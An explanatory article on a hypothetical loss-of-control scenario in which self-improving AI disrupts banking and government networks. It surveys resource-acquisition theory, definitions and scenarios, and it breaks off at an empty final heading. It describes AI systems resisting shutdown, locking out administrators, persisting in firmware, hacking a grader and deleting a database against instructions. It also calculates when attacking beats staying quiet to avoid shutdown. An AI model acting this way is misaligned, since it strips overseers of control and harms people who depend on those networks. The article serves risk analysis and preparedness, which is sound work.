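# Self-improving AI and the disruption of financial and government networks: a loss-of-control scenario

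## What the scenario says and how its parts connect

Researchers and governments study several loss-of-control scenarios, including one in which a self-improving AI system disrupts financial and government networks. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. In this scenario, the system improves its own capabilities, changes how it uses computing power, money and access, and finally disables networks that banks and public agencies depend on, in a way that people cannot easily stop. The full sequence is hypothetical, although parts of it have occurred separately.

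Interest in the scenario has grown with the spread of agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, often without a person approving each one. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who set out research priorities agreed at a meeting in Singapore, the deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025 and agents became more autonomous. Lawmakers have also responded. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report.

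Analysts disagree about what would cause such an event. Some expect that an AI system with unintended aims would seize resources and attack. Others worry more that a trusted system would paralyse the networks it was running. Many security specialists see familiar failures that known methods can contain.

### The five links

The scenario joins five events:

1. An AI system improves itself. It raises its own capability, or its successor's, by changing code, training, tools or instructions.
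2. It reallocates resources, changing how computing power, money, data or access is shared among its activities, with or without permission.
3. Its activity reaches networks that banks or government agencies use.
4. Those networks fail, so that payments stop, records become unavailable or an agency cannot deliver a service.
5. People cannot promptly regain control.

The scenario requires that the AI system gain access to the networks, that the networks fail, and that regaining control take time. Without access, the problem stays on the operator's computers. If the system is out of control but never brings a network down, the situation is serious for its owner, but banks keep settling payments. If engineers can stop the system and restore service within minutes, the event is the kind of outage that banks and agencies already handle.

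Self-improvement and reallocation worsen the harm but are not required for it. A bank could give an ordinary, unchanging system authority over its payment operations, and one error there could halt payments. If the system has also been improving itself, earlier safety tests may no longer describe the system engineers are trying to stop. Reallocation can give it more speed or more running copies, either of which lengthens the recovery. A system that starts with no connection to any bank or agency is an exception, because it must gain access before it can cause this harm.

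The people who deploy an AI system largely decide how much access it starts with. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, lists three features of a system's surroundings that affect the risk. Criticality is the importance of the systems it interacts with, such as financial systems. Access is the
 channels it can act through, such as an internet connection or cloud computing. Permissions are the actions it is authorized to take, such as running code or starting a financial transaction. An agent with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model.

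There can be strong evidence for one link in the scenario but little for the whole sequence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible so far, but concludes that regulators should keep monitoring the components that would make one possible, particularly as models become more autonomous.

### Why a system with a goal would move its resources

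The idea of runaway self-improvement goes back to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine of more than human intelligence could design better machines. This would set off an "intelligence explosion" and make the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Good's argument covers the machine's capability, but not what it would do with the computers, money and energy within its reach.

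Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose company was working on self-improving software, took up that question in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) and in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008. The argument begins with a system that picks whichever action it expects to serve its goal best. It applies to almost any goal, because playing chess, earning money and proving theorems all use time, matter and energy, and a system gets further if it has more of these or uses what it has better.

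Omohundro then argues that self-improvement pushes systems of very different design towards this kind of behaviour. A system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, burning fuel and gaining nothing by its own standards. If it could inspect and rewrite itself, it would benefit from removing such loops. A theorem from economics implies that a system with no such weaknesses left must act as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the system thinks each one is.

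Several "drives" follow, which Omohundro defines as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The two that concern resources are the efficiency drive, to get more out of what the system already has, and the acquisition drive, to obtain more. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains that a system benefits from improving itself because it spends resources on a better algorithm once and gains from it for as long as it runs. The same essay describes how a chess-playing robot's harmless goal leads it to need computing power and money, and then to break into computers and rob banks.

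Efficiency has a precise rule, which Omohundro calls the resource balance principle. The illustration is a body with limited room for a heart and lungs. If a slightly larger heart would do more for the body than the same space does as lung, the heart should grow at the lungs' expense, and the shifting should stop when a little more space would be worth the same in either organ. In symbols, a system that divides a fixed stock R among n uses chooses the amounts x₁, …, xₙ to make the total value V as large as possible. Where each use has diminishing returns and receives something, the best division satisfies

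∂V/∂x₁ = ∂V/∂x₂ = … = ∂V/∂xₙ.

The marginal gain, or the value of a little more, is then equal across all uses. If the returns to some use did not diminish, the rule could fail and that use might take up the entire stock.

A small example shows the rule at work. Let a system have 100 units of computing to divide between its task (t), self-improvement (s) and its own security (p), and let the total value be

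V = 60 ln t + 30 ln s + 10 ln p.

The natural logarithm, ln, expresses diminishing returns because each doubling of the amount put into a use adds the same value. One more unit is worth about 60/t in the task, 30/s in self-improvement and 10/p in security. The weights 60, 30 and 10 are invented for illustration.

| Units for task / self-improvement / security | Value of one more unit in each use | Total value |
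|---|---|---|
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 0.75 / 3 / 1 | 355.0 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 370.7 |
| 120 / 60 / 20 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 440.0 |

Suppose the system's operators start it at 80, 10 and 10. At that split, an extra unit is worth four times as much in self-improvement as in the task, so the system gains by moving 20 units across, and it stops at 60, 30 and 10. The task has lost a quarter of its computing although the goal has not changed. The system would move more if it expected to run for longer, because a better algorithm would have more time to save the computing used to develop it. A job that ends tonight leaves little time for this. If a longer horizon tripled the weight on self-improvement from 30 to 90, self-improvement would take about 56 of the 100 units and the task would keep 37.5.

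So far the system has only rearranged its own stock. If it can also obtain computing from outside at some cost per unit, measured on the same scale as V, it gains by taking more as long as the next unit is worth more than it costs. At 100 units, well divided, the next unit is worth 1, so at a cost of 1 the system stays at its present size. At a cost of 0.5 it would grow to 200 units, the last row of the table, and at 0.1 it would grow to 1,000. At zero cost it would never stop growing, because another unit always adds something.

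"Cost" here means anything that counts against the acquisition in the system's calculation: the price, the effort, the chance that somebody notices and shuts it down, or a penalty that designers have put into the goal. Slowing down a bank's servers harms the bank, but that harm doesn't affect the calculation unless the goal gives it weight. The figures also show why acquisition worries people more than rebalancing. Rebalancing 100 units raised the total by about 16, and then doubling the stock raised it by another 69.

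Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the point about outside resources into theorems. Their model divides the world into regions, and an agent chooses the plan with the best final result. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that ties up resources and later returns more than it used, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. A "free lunch" yields resources without requiring any at the start. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, is able to extract the resources there, and could use them to achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan extracts them. An agent that cares somewhat about the region still takes the resources if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose by disturbing the region.

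These theorems describe what an ideal maximiser would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on, and that the results may reveal little about which strategies a real, limited algorithm would find. The model therefore supports a claim about an AI's incentives, but not about its abilities. Designers could still avoid the danger the model describes, either by not building systems that maximise without limit or by choosing goals that give enough weight to the things people want left alone.

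*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, raises a more basic objection. It argues that an optimising algorithm has goals only in a manner of speaking, and only within the space of options it was built to search. A chess program searches over chess moves, so robbing a bank is not among its options. This seems right for chess programs, and it counts against Omohundro's choice of example. The objection is weaker for an agent that can write and run code, open accounts and send payments, because its options include actions in the outside world. Only observation can settle the separate question of whether such an agent pursues a goal consistently enough for the marginal rule to describe its behaviour.

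Current systems carry out parts of the self-improvement that Good and Omohundro had in mind. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey of the technical work, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count a process as self-improvement if it runs without continuous human supervision and each round builds on the one before. In the complete loop, a model would gather its own training data, select the useful part, train on it, refine its answers and evaluate the result. Yang and colleagues present this loop as a vision for the field and find that most research so far concentrates on a single stage. Agents fit most naturally into the stage when a model is in use, because they plan, revise and draw on memory as they work. They can do this without any change to the underlying model. Even this limited form matters for the scenario, because an agent that learns from its own work may gain abilities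 it lacked when it was last tested.

### Two definitions, tested on a deleted database

Whether people have lost control in a given case depends on the definition. Stix and colleagues reviewed a range of definitions and focused on two that came from broad consultation, one from the European Union and one from the International AI Safety Report.

The EU text is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it commit to assessing and reducing the systemic risks of their most capable models. The Code lists loss of control among these risks and defines it as the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible sources it names include self-improvement, misalignment (aims that developers or users did not intend), deception and self-replication. The definition sets no minimum level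 of damage and does not require the loss of control to last. Elsewhere, the Code lists irreversibility as one of several traits that can contribute to a systemic risk but are not essential to it.

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report defined loss of control more strictly, requiring that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues observed that this wording left unclear whether a case counts when recovery is possible but extremely hard and expensive. The 2026 edition includes such cases by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this newer definition and bases its emergency response plans on the difference between the two conditions.

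The definitions differ on a real case in which a coding agent deleted a company's entire production database, the live records its service ran on, despite explicit instructions to make no changes. Stix and colleagues conclude that the EU definition covers the event because the user could not reliably direct the system. The 2025 Report's definition does not, because regaining control was simple. The 2026 definition does not cover it either, because stopping the agent was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The Code also requires a systemic risk to affect the whole EU market, so the loss of one company's database shows the kind of failure the Code addresses, but at a much smaller scale.

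The Report's definition does not depend on whether the company ever recovered its data. It concerns whether people can regain control of the system, and the damage may last weeks longer than the loss of control. Stix and colleagues make a similar distinction. They measure an event's persistence by how hard it would be to stop, as with a row of dominoes in mid-fall, and leave out the work of repairing the damage afterward.

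The distinction becomes important once a bank is involved. If the same agent deleted settlement records in a payment system, the shared network through which banks settle what they owe one another, operators might disconnect it within a minute but need a week to rebuild the records. The EU wording would apply and the Report's would not, although the banks would suffer far more harm than the company that lost its database. If copies of the agent also kept running, and operators could remove them only by closing the network for that week, regaining control would be extremely costly and the 2026 definition would apply as well. It is debatable whether the 2025 wording would apply, since a week's closure is a clear path to regaining control, though a ruinous one.

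The full scenario resembles the version in which copies of the system survive, which Stix and colleagues would class as bounded loss of control if people could eventually contain it. The version in which the system is quickly disconnected can do as much economic damage, and it doesn't require the system to improve itself or resist. The definition also affects any count of past incidents. Stix and colleagues argue that under the EU wording, loss of control was arguably already happening in 2025, even in cases as minor as a system cheating on a test it was told to complete. Under the Report's 2025 wording, they thought it implausible that any system then on the market would qualify.

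## The view that a misaligned AI would seize resources and attack

Omohundro's argument explains why a system with almost any goal would want more resources. It does not explain why the goal would be one that its developers disliked, or why the system would turn on banks and governments. People who expect an attack fill in both steps. Applied to financial and government networks, their case, known as the power-seeking argument, runs as follows:

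1. Companies will build AI systems that can plan and act over long periods and that match or exceed people at programming and hacking.
2. Some of these systems will have aims that nobody intended.
3. More computing power, money and access would help a system achieve most aims.
4. A system usually fails to achieve its aim if people shut it down or correct it, so it has a reason to prevent both.
5. Banks and state networks hold resources worth taking, and people rely on the same networks to find and stop a system that is out of control.
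6. A system that expects to succeed will therefore take what it can from these networks, and will disable them if that helps it keep running.

The claim about unintended aims has experimental support. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes two ways training can produce such aims. In goal misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing, while in goal misgeneralization they reward the right thing but the system learns a different aim that happened to earn the same reward. In one example of the latter, an agent playing a video game was rewarded only for collecting a coin. It learned to go to the end of the level instead, which was a good way to reach the coin during training but not afterwards. This mistaken aim was harmless, and the agent could pursue it only inside the game. The power-seeking argument depends on the same thing happening in systems that make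 long-term plans in the outside world.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override a system as a disadvantage to the system, whatever its goal. This can apply even when developers intend an ordinary goal, such as "promote human welfare". If the system learns a distorted version of that goal, it has an incentive to remove the override so that it can pursue the distorted version. In *on the loose*, an essay on AI agents that escape human control, Ball (2026) adds that none of this requires consciousness. An agent with a long-term objective may protect its computing power, money, passwords and copies simply because losing them would hinder the objective.

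Under these premises, a system has a reason to attack, but other considerations can outweigh it. A system has a stronger reason not to attack the bank if it puts enough weight on obeying the law or thinks it would probably be caught. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the condition that the system expects to succeed.

### Two worked scenarios

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt imagined a successor to GPT-4 that was superhuman at programming, hacking and persuasion, and could plan about as well as a human. Its developers have trained it to look for useful information, but only when a user's request calls for it. A curious user asks for everything it can find about physics. The model stops after five or ten facts, so the user keeps prompting it until it continues in a loop, then leaves it running for several weeks. Because language models tend to continue the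 pattern of their own earlier output, after a long enough run of gathering information the drive to gather more overrides the model's safety training.

Extra computing power would speed up the search, so the model breaks into other people's machines and runs thousands of copies of itself on them. It also takes over surveillance cameras and messaging servers for the information they carry. People would eventually notice and shut it down, so it disrupts power grids, communication networks and defence systems to prevent this.

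Steinhardt also checked whether the computing would suffice. One copy working at human speed would need at most about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, so 10¹⁸ per second would support

10¹⁸ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500 copies.

In one week, 2,500 copies could do about 48 years of work. In 2023, a third of the chips at one of the smaller cloud companies could have run them. Systems engineers whom Steinhardt consulted expected hijacked home computers to be about a thousand times less efficient, so the same 10¹⁸ calculations would support only two or three copies. The scenario is much more plausible if the model can break into datacentres, which Steinhardt also thought more likely.

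This was one of four scenarios. Steinhardt put the chance that "something like it" was possible at between 3% and 20% for each, and found two of the others more plausible than this one.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) is about systems that learn the wrong aim from a correct reward. It includes a story in which copies of an AI system steal billions of dollars from financial systems and use the money to bribe people. Bribery would make sense for a system that had learned to seek people's approval of its work, whether or not the work was good. Shah and colleagues call the story implausible as written, but they don't rule it out.

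The model in Steinhardt's story cripples infrastructure but takes no money, while the AI in the other story steals from banks and needs them to stay open so that the people it bribes can spend the money. Neither story explains why an AI would bring down a payment system.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the argument rested mainly on theory and on stories like these. Then several AI companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked real systems. On 23 September, the Associated Press reported that researchers and experts found it increasingly plausible that an AI could break away and pursue its own agenda (*Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios*, 2026).

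Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower progress earlier that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program that graded them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

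This forecast assumes that the misalignment stays the same while capability increases. It could therefore be wrong if progress slows or if developers correct the behaviour in time. Amodei thinks such a correction is achievable. The essay proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The follow-up also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build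 ever more capable successors.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in the matter. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that competition for profit makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Karpf mainly asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The conflict of interest is a good reason to look for similar warnings from people outside the companies, though it does not make the forecast wrong.

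The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control* at the end of October. According to a summary by Euronews (2026), *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch*, the next big risk is agents that never stop, more than agents that go rogue on a task. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a humorous blog post written in the voice of an AI, gives a fuller account. In that account, CNAS distinguishes persistent agents, which run outside human control but still pursue a fixed task, from sovereign agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely.

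According to Hermes, an agent must be able to keep its own model and computing running and to change its own goals to be minimally sovereign. Five more capabilities would make it harder to remove: acquiring resources, multiplying across many machines, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. The agents in the summer's incidents were persistent at most, but CNAS treats the incidents as warning shots and expects sovereign agents to be possible soon, if they are not already. It wants AI companies to test for these capabilities and Congress to make anyone who releases a sovereign agent liable for the harm.

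The CNAS list makes the argument easier to test, because evaluators can look for each capability separately. It also shows that a misaligned goal need not come from training, since an agent might change its goal later or somebody might release it on purpose. Ball reports meeting people, some well funded, who intend to release swarms of self-sustaining agents.

### Why attack networks that the AI needs?

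Running an AI system costs money for chips and electricity. Ball identifies this cost as the only limit on self-replication inherent to AI. Agents that had escaped human control would have to earn or steal what they need to run. Ball expects some to do online piecework and others to turn to crime, and compares their possible relations with people to those between species in an ecosystem, which can be mutually beneficial as well as predatory or parasitic.

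All of these ways of surviving depend on working institutions. Stolen deposits have value only while banks honour them, and renting computing power requires a working payment system. Power companies need to pay their suppliers, and chip factories need customs offices and ports. An AI trying to survive would seem to have as much reason as anyone to keep banks and governments working.

This is the most serious objection to the claim that a misaligned AI would attack, but it applies much less to theft. The power-seeking argument fairly directly supports quiet exploitation, in which a system takes money, data or computing power while the network keeps running, and gains most if nobody notices. Open disruption, which stops the network, needs a further reason, since it destroys something useful to the system and alerts everyone to the problem.

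A simple comparison shows when that reason might exist. Let V be the value to the system of carrying on with the networks working, and v the smaller value of carrying on with them broken. Let q be the chance that people shut the system down if it stays quiet, and r the chance if it attacks. If being shut down is worth nothing to the system, attacking is the better choice only when

(1 − r)v > (1 − q)V.

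Suppose, with invented figures, that a system that avoids shutdown gets a value V of 100 if it stayed quiet and v of 40 if it attacked. If staying quiet carries a 10% chance of shutdown, q, the system can expect 90 from staying quiet and at most 40 from attacking, so it stays quiet. If q rises to 80%, staying quiet is worth only 20, and attacking is better if it brings the chance of shutdown below 50%. Even an attack that made shutdown impossible would be worthwhile only if q were greater than 1 − v/V, which here is 60%.

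So dependence protects the networks while the system detects no threat, but much less once people have found it and are about to act. This fits Steinhardt's story, in which the model attacks only after it infers that people will try to stop it. A system trying to avoid shutdown would attack whatever people need to find it and switch it off, such as communications or the responsible agencies' computers. Stopping payments between banks would not keep an engineer from cutting the power to a datacentre. On this reasoning, banks are more likely to fail because they lose power or communications than because the system targets them.

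An AI might also cause a disruption as a distraction. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, applies to AI an old problem in nuclear strategy, in which a third party may provoke or worsen a crisis between two nuclear-armed states for its own gain. By analogy, an AI could cause a short outage to occupy the people who would otherwise be looking for it. The objection has less force here because a brief or local outage would leave most of what the AI depends on intact. Such an outage would also do less damage than the full scenario describes.

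An AI could also disrupt networks as a side effect, without making any such calculation. In another of Steinhardt's scenarios, a government uses an AI system to attack a single target. The system has learned to copy itself onto hijacked computers and to make smaller versions that fit them. Some of the smaller versions are no longer restricted to the original target and copy themselves everywhere. Because these spread best, they become the most common, and they bring down digital infrastructure around the world. Steinhardt ranked this among the two most plausible of the four scenarios. Each copy may depend on the infrastructure, but one copy could not save it by holding back. Defenders could also cause an outage if a bank had to disconnect its own systems to remove the copies.

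Those who expect an attack can also reply that the dependence is temporary. Shah and colleagues suggest that a more ambitious AI might wait before acting. As a system gains its own supply of power, chips and machines to maintain them, v in the comparison above moves closer to V, and an attack becomes worthwhile at a much lower risk of shutdown. The dependence may also be only partial. Ball expects swarms of agents to spread across dozens of cloud providers, and such a swarm could survive the collapse of one country's networks.

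One defense of the argument is that a misaligned AI would wait to attack until it could do without people. This makes the argument harder to test, because an AI that was waiting to attack and a harmless one would both leave the networks alone. But an AI preparing to do without people would have to acquire a great deal of computing power, money and equipment, which should leave traces in bills, accounts and power use. Waiting would also delay the attack until AI controls far more of the physical economy than it does now, so this defense gives little support to forecasts of a deliberate attack on banks within a year or two.

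A near-term attack is easier to imagine from a system that does not plan for its own survival. Amodei describes the agents in the Hugging Face incident as sacrificing themselves for the success of the group, and such agents would not spare a network just because they would need it later. But the same behaviour is evidence against the premise that AI systems will resist being shut down. Ball notes that those agents did not copy themselves elsewhere or look for other computers to run on, and that their operator could still have cut the power.

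## The view that a trusted AI would paralyse the networks it runs

Some researchers see a danger in the authority that people willingly give AI systems, because a system that already runs part of a network does not have to break into it. If a bank, utility or ministry gives a useful system wide permissions, the system could cause a failure by doing its job in a way that nobody foresaw, without escaping or having a hostile aim. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that unintended failures of AI in essential services could cause widespread disruption.

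This view also avoids the main objection to the idea of a deliberate attack, which is that an AI would spare the networks it depends on. A system that doesn't consider its own survival has no reason to spare them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If security software blocks a hospital's records, the managers can no longer treat patients as they intend, whatever the software's goal. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superhuman ability can cause such losses. However, the definition is so broad that an ordinary power cut could also count as a loss of control.

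### CyberChain Reaction

Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux described a failure of this kind in *Not Just Superintelligence*, published in July 2025 in a newsletter of the American research organisation RAND. Stix and colleagues quote the scenario, "CyberChain Reaction", in their literature review.

Organisations quickly adopt a security AI because it sharply reduces incidents, and by 2027 it works across many sectors. In 2028 it begins to pursue "perfect security". It floods staff with alerts, acts on its own and counts human delay as a risk. It then locks out administrators, and its restrictions disrupt government, banking, health care and transport. When people try to shut it down, it treats the attempt as a threat and tightens the restrictions. Organisations eventually take their systems offline, but the AI persists in backups and in firmware, the basic software built into devices. Recovery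 is slow because there are few staff and records are inaccessible.

Each step implies a permission that somebody granted, and at each one somebody could have intervened.

| What happens | Permission it implies | Chance to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| The AI spreads across sectors | To monitor and change many organisations' networks | Buyers or regulators keep some essential services on other products |
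| It floods staff with alerts and acts alone | To act without approval | Managers return it to giving advice once staff cannot keep up |
| It locks out administrators | To suspend any account, including its supervisors' | An administrator uses an account outside its authority |
| Its restrictions disrupt services | To block connections in live systems | Each operator restores its earlier settings |
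| It treats shutdown as a threat | To judge commands directed at itself | Engineers cut its power or network connection |
| It persists after removal | To write to firmware and backups | Operators keep clean copies that it cannot alter |

Early intervention is easy, since a manager only has to buy a different product or change a setting. After the lockout, people need a route into the system that the AI does not control. The power to suspend administrators is therefore the critical permission, because it allows the product to suspend the people who supervise it. Organisations have a good reason to grant it anyway. An attacker who steals an administrator's account can do great damage, so a security product that could not suspend such accounts would leave a serious gap.

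The AI in this story is misaligned but not hostile. It pursues security at the expense of keeping services usable, although its users wanted both. It also resists shutdown, much as the power-seeking argument predicts, but only because it classifies the command as another attack on the network.

### Blackouts and the production web

Kalra and Boudreaux wrote a similar scenario about electricity. American utilities hand much of the grid to increasingly powerful AI systems, which turn out to optimise for the wrong target. The systems impose blackouts to balance supply and demand, and make them longer and more frequent as the benefits shrink. People buy batteries, which adds to demand. The AI systems respond by taking control of power plants and slowing battery production, and by 2028 some block human intervention entirely. Governments then remove AI from critical infrastructure, but public services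 deteriorate.

The feedback between blackouts and batteries is believable because the shortage grows even though households and AI systems each respond sensibly to the other. The argument is weak on battery production, because utilities do not run battery factories and so cannot give an AI authority over them. The AI systems would have to get that access some other way, which brings back the questions about power-seeking that this view was meant to avoid.

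*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) uses a game-theory model of a power grid to study a milder version of the problem. In the model, AI could make the grid less efficient if enough participants used it, nothing limited their possible actions, and clearly inefficient decisions could occur. This gives some support to the idea that AI can harm a network without a hostile aim, but it does not show that the harm would extend to blackouts.

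Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's "production web" scenario, from *TASRA* (2023), involves the whole economy. Companies hand their management to AI systems and trade more and more with one another, until people can no longer steer the result. Humanity must then agree on when and how to stop the web physically. In the best case, the shutdown leads to decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine, and in the worst, humanity dies out before it can organise a defence.

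The obstacle to switching off the AI differs in each scenario. The security AI has locked out its administrators. The grid's operators eventually remove the AI, but services are worse without it. Nobody has the authority to stop the production web, and stopping it would hurt everyone. Stix and colleagues class the first two scenarios, and the better ending of the third, as bounded loss of control, with damage in the trillions of dollars.

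### How dependence grows

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, that dependence on AI grows through small decisions, each sensible at the time. Even competent organisations could hand over a great deal this way. In the electricity industry, for example, getting more capacity out of existing infrastructure is cheaper than building more and is the fastest way to meet extra demand, according to *AI for the Grid*, published by CSIS, a think tank in Washington. A utility that uses AI for this benefits at once, but it may discover only years later that few of its staff can still run the grid without it.

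*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* calls the result "slow capture", in which, over years, critical sectors come to depend on AI, people lose their skills and oversight weakens. Competition can speed this up. Stix and colleagues expect some organisations to accept more risk to keep pace with rivals, so a bank might grant an AI permissions that it would have withheld if every other bank had withheld them too.

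Dependence also makes people less willing to intervene. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe operators who know that they should take a system offline but refuse to, because their revenue, services or reputation depend on it. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a bank suspects a fault in an AI system. Let H be the harm if the fault is real and the bank does nothing, S the cost of switching the system off, and q the probability that the fault is real. If switching off prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

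qH > S, or q > S/H.

In an invented example, a bank's AI could do $20 million of harm. While staff can still do the work by hand, switching it off might cost $1 million, so a suspicion of just over 5% justifies doing so. If years of small savings raise that cost to $10 million, the bank will wait until it is more than 50% sure, even though nobody there decided to demand stronger evidence.

Dependence on a trusted AI does not have to end in paralysis. A bank that relies more on a system has more reason to test it and to pay for a fallback. Gradual change also leaves time to notice the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* suggests that loss of control would come gradually and then suddenly, and probably not overnight. But Barrett and colleagues point out that organisations often relax their safeguards after a time without accidents, even if they have only been lucky.

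### Failures without a wrong aim

The security and grid stories both begin with an AI pursuing the wrong target. Stix and colleagues argue that the danger would remain even if researchers solved misalignment, because a system with no unintended aim can still fail, which they call a pure malfunction. Their example is GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models that gave strange answers to certain prompts. When users asked what one very rare string of characters referred to, the model explained the word "distribute" instead.

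That error was harmless because the model could only write text. Stix and colleagues worry about a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. They expect economic and strategic pressure to bring society to this point. Misalignment or a pure malfunction could then trigger the loss of control. They compare every deployment to a roll of the dice because people often discover a malfunction only when it happens, so nobody can prove in advance that a system is free of malfunctions.

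The comparison is fair, but it leaves open how many sides the dice have. If each of n independent deployments has a chance p of a malfunction that leads to loss of control, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For 100 deployments, this gives 63% if p is 1%, but about 1% if p is 0.01%. Stix and colleagues do not estimate p, so although their argument is good evidence that the risk will never be zero, it does little to show whether the risk is large.

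A pure malfunction also explains less of the CyberChain story. It could easily block every payment at a bank, but failed software would not usually treat the engineers as attackers, so they could switch it off and begin repairs. The paralysis would last only if the malfunction locked people out or the bank could not work without the system.

### A fraud-blocking AI as a faulty control loop

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to analyse accidents in which every component works as designed. It is based on the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a matter of control. In this model, an accident becomes possible when nobody keeps a system within its safe limits. STPA has four steps. Analysts identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, map the system's control loops, list unsafe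 control actions, and work out what could cause each one.

In a control loop, a controller sends commands to a process through an actuator and receives information about it through a sensor. The controller chooses commands using a process model, which is its understanding of how the process behaves. Barrett and colleagues apply the method to people who control a system containing AI. They leave AI controllers to future work, but the same concepts can describe them.

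A bank might use an AI to block payments that look fraudulent. The AI controls the payments and learns from customers' reports of fraud. The bank's fraud team controls the AI by changing its settings or suspending it, and monitors its performance on a dashboard. STPA distinguishes four kinds of unsafe action, and both the AI and the team can take all four.

| Unsafe action | By the AI, when blocking payments | By the team, when suspending the AI |
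|---|---|---|
| Missing when necessary | A fraudulent payment goes through | A faulty AI keeps running |
| Taken when unnecessary | Wages do not arrive | A sound AI is off during a wave of fraud |
| Taken at the wrong time | The block comes after the money has gone | The suspension comes after payday |
| Lasting the wrong time | The block remains after the customer proves their identity | The AI returns before anyone has fixed it |

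Now suppose that a payroll company changes its software. Its wage payments look unfamiliar, and the AI blocks 1,000 of them. Each blocked payment leads to two new attempts on average. Repeated attempts look a little like fraud, so the AI blocks 30% of them. The first 1,000 blocks lead to 600 more, then 360, and the total approaches

1,000 / (1 − 2 × 0.3) = 2,500.

If the AI learns to treat repeated attempts as more suspicious and blocks 60% of them, each round is 1.2 times as large as the one before. The tenth round after the original error contains about 6,200 blocked payments, which brings the total to roughly 32,000. The total keeps growing until somebody intervenes or customers stop retrying.

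The main fault is in the feedback. Customers report fraud that the AI missed, but the AI receives no signal when it blocks a genuine payment, so it counts these blocks as fraud prevented. The team's dashboard uses the same count, so the errors look like excellent performance. The team's process model is also out of date, because the team still expects the AI to block 30% of repeated attempts. If each round takes ten minutes and the team checks the dashboard every two hours, all ten rounds can happen between two checks.

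Once the fraud team notices, it can still suspend its AI. In CyberChain Reaction, the AI also controls the means of suspending it. Barrett and colleagues consider a related failure, in which an AI with its own goals manipulates the authentication system so that its controller looks like an impostor. The security AI does not need to manipulate anything, because its role includes deciding who is an impostor.

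STPA helps find faults like these before an accident but does not estimate how likely they are. Barrett and colleagues also caution that no hazard analysis method is certain to find every path to a loss of control.

### From one bank to a whole country

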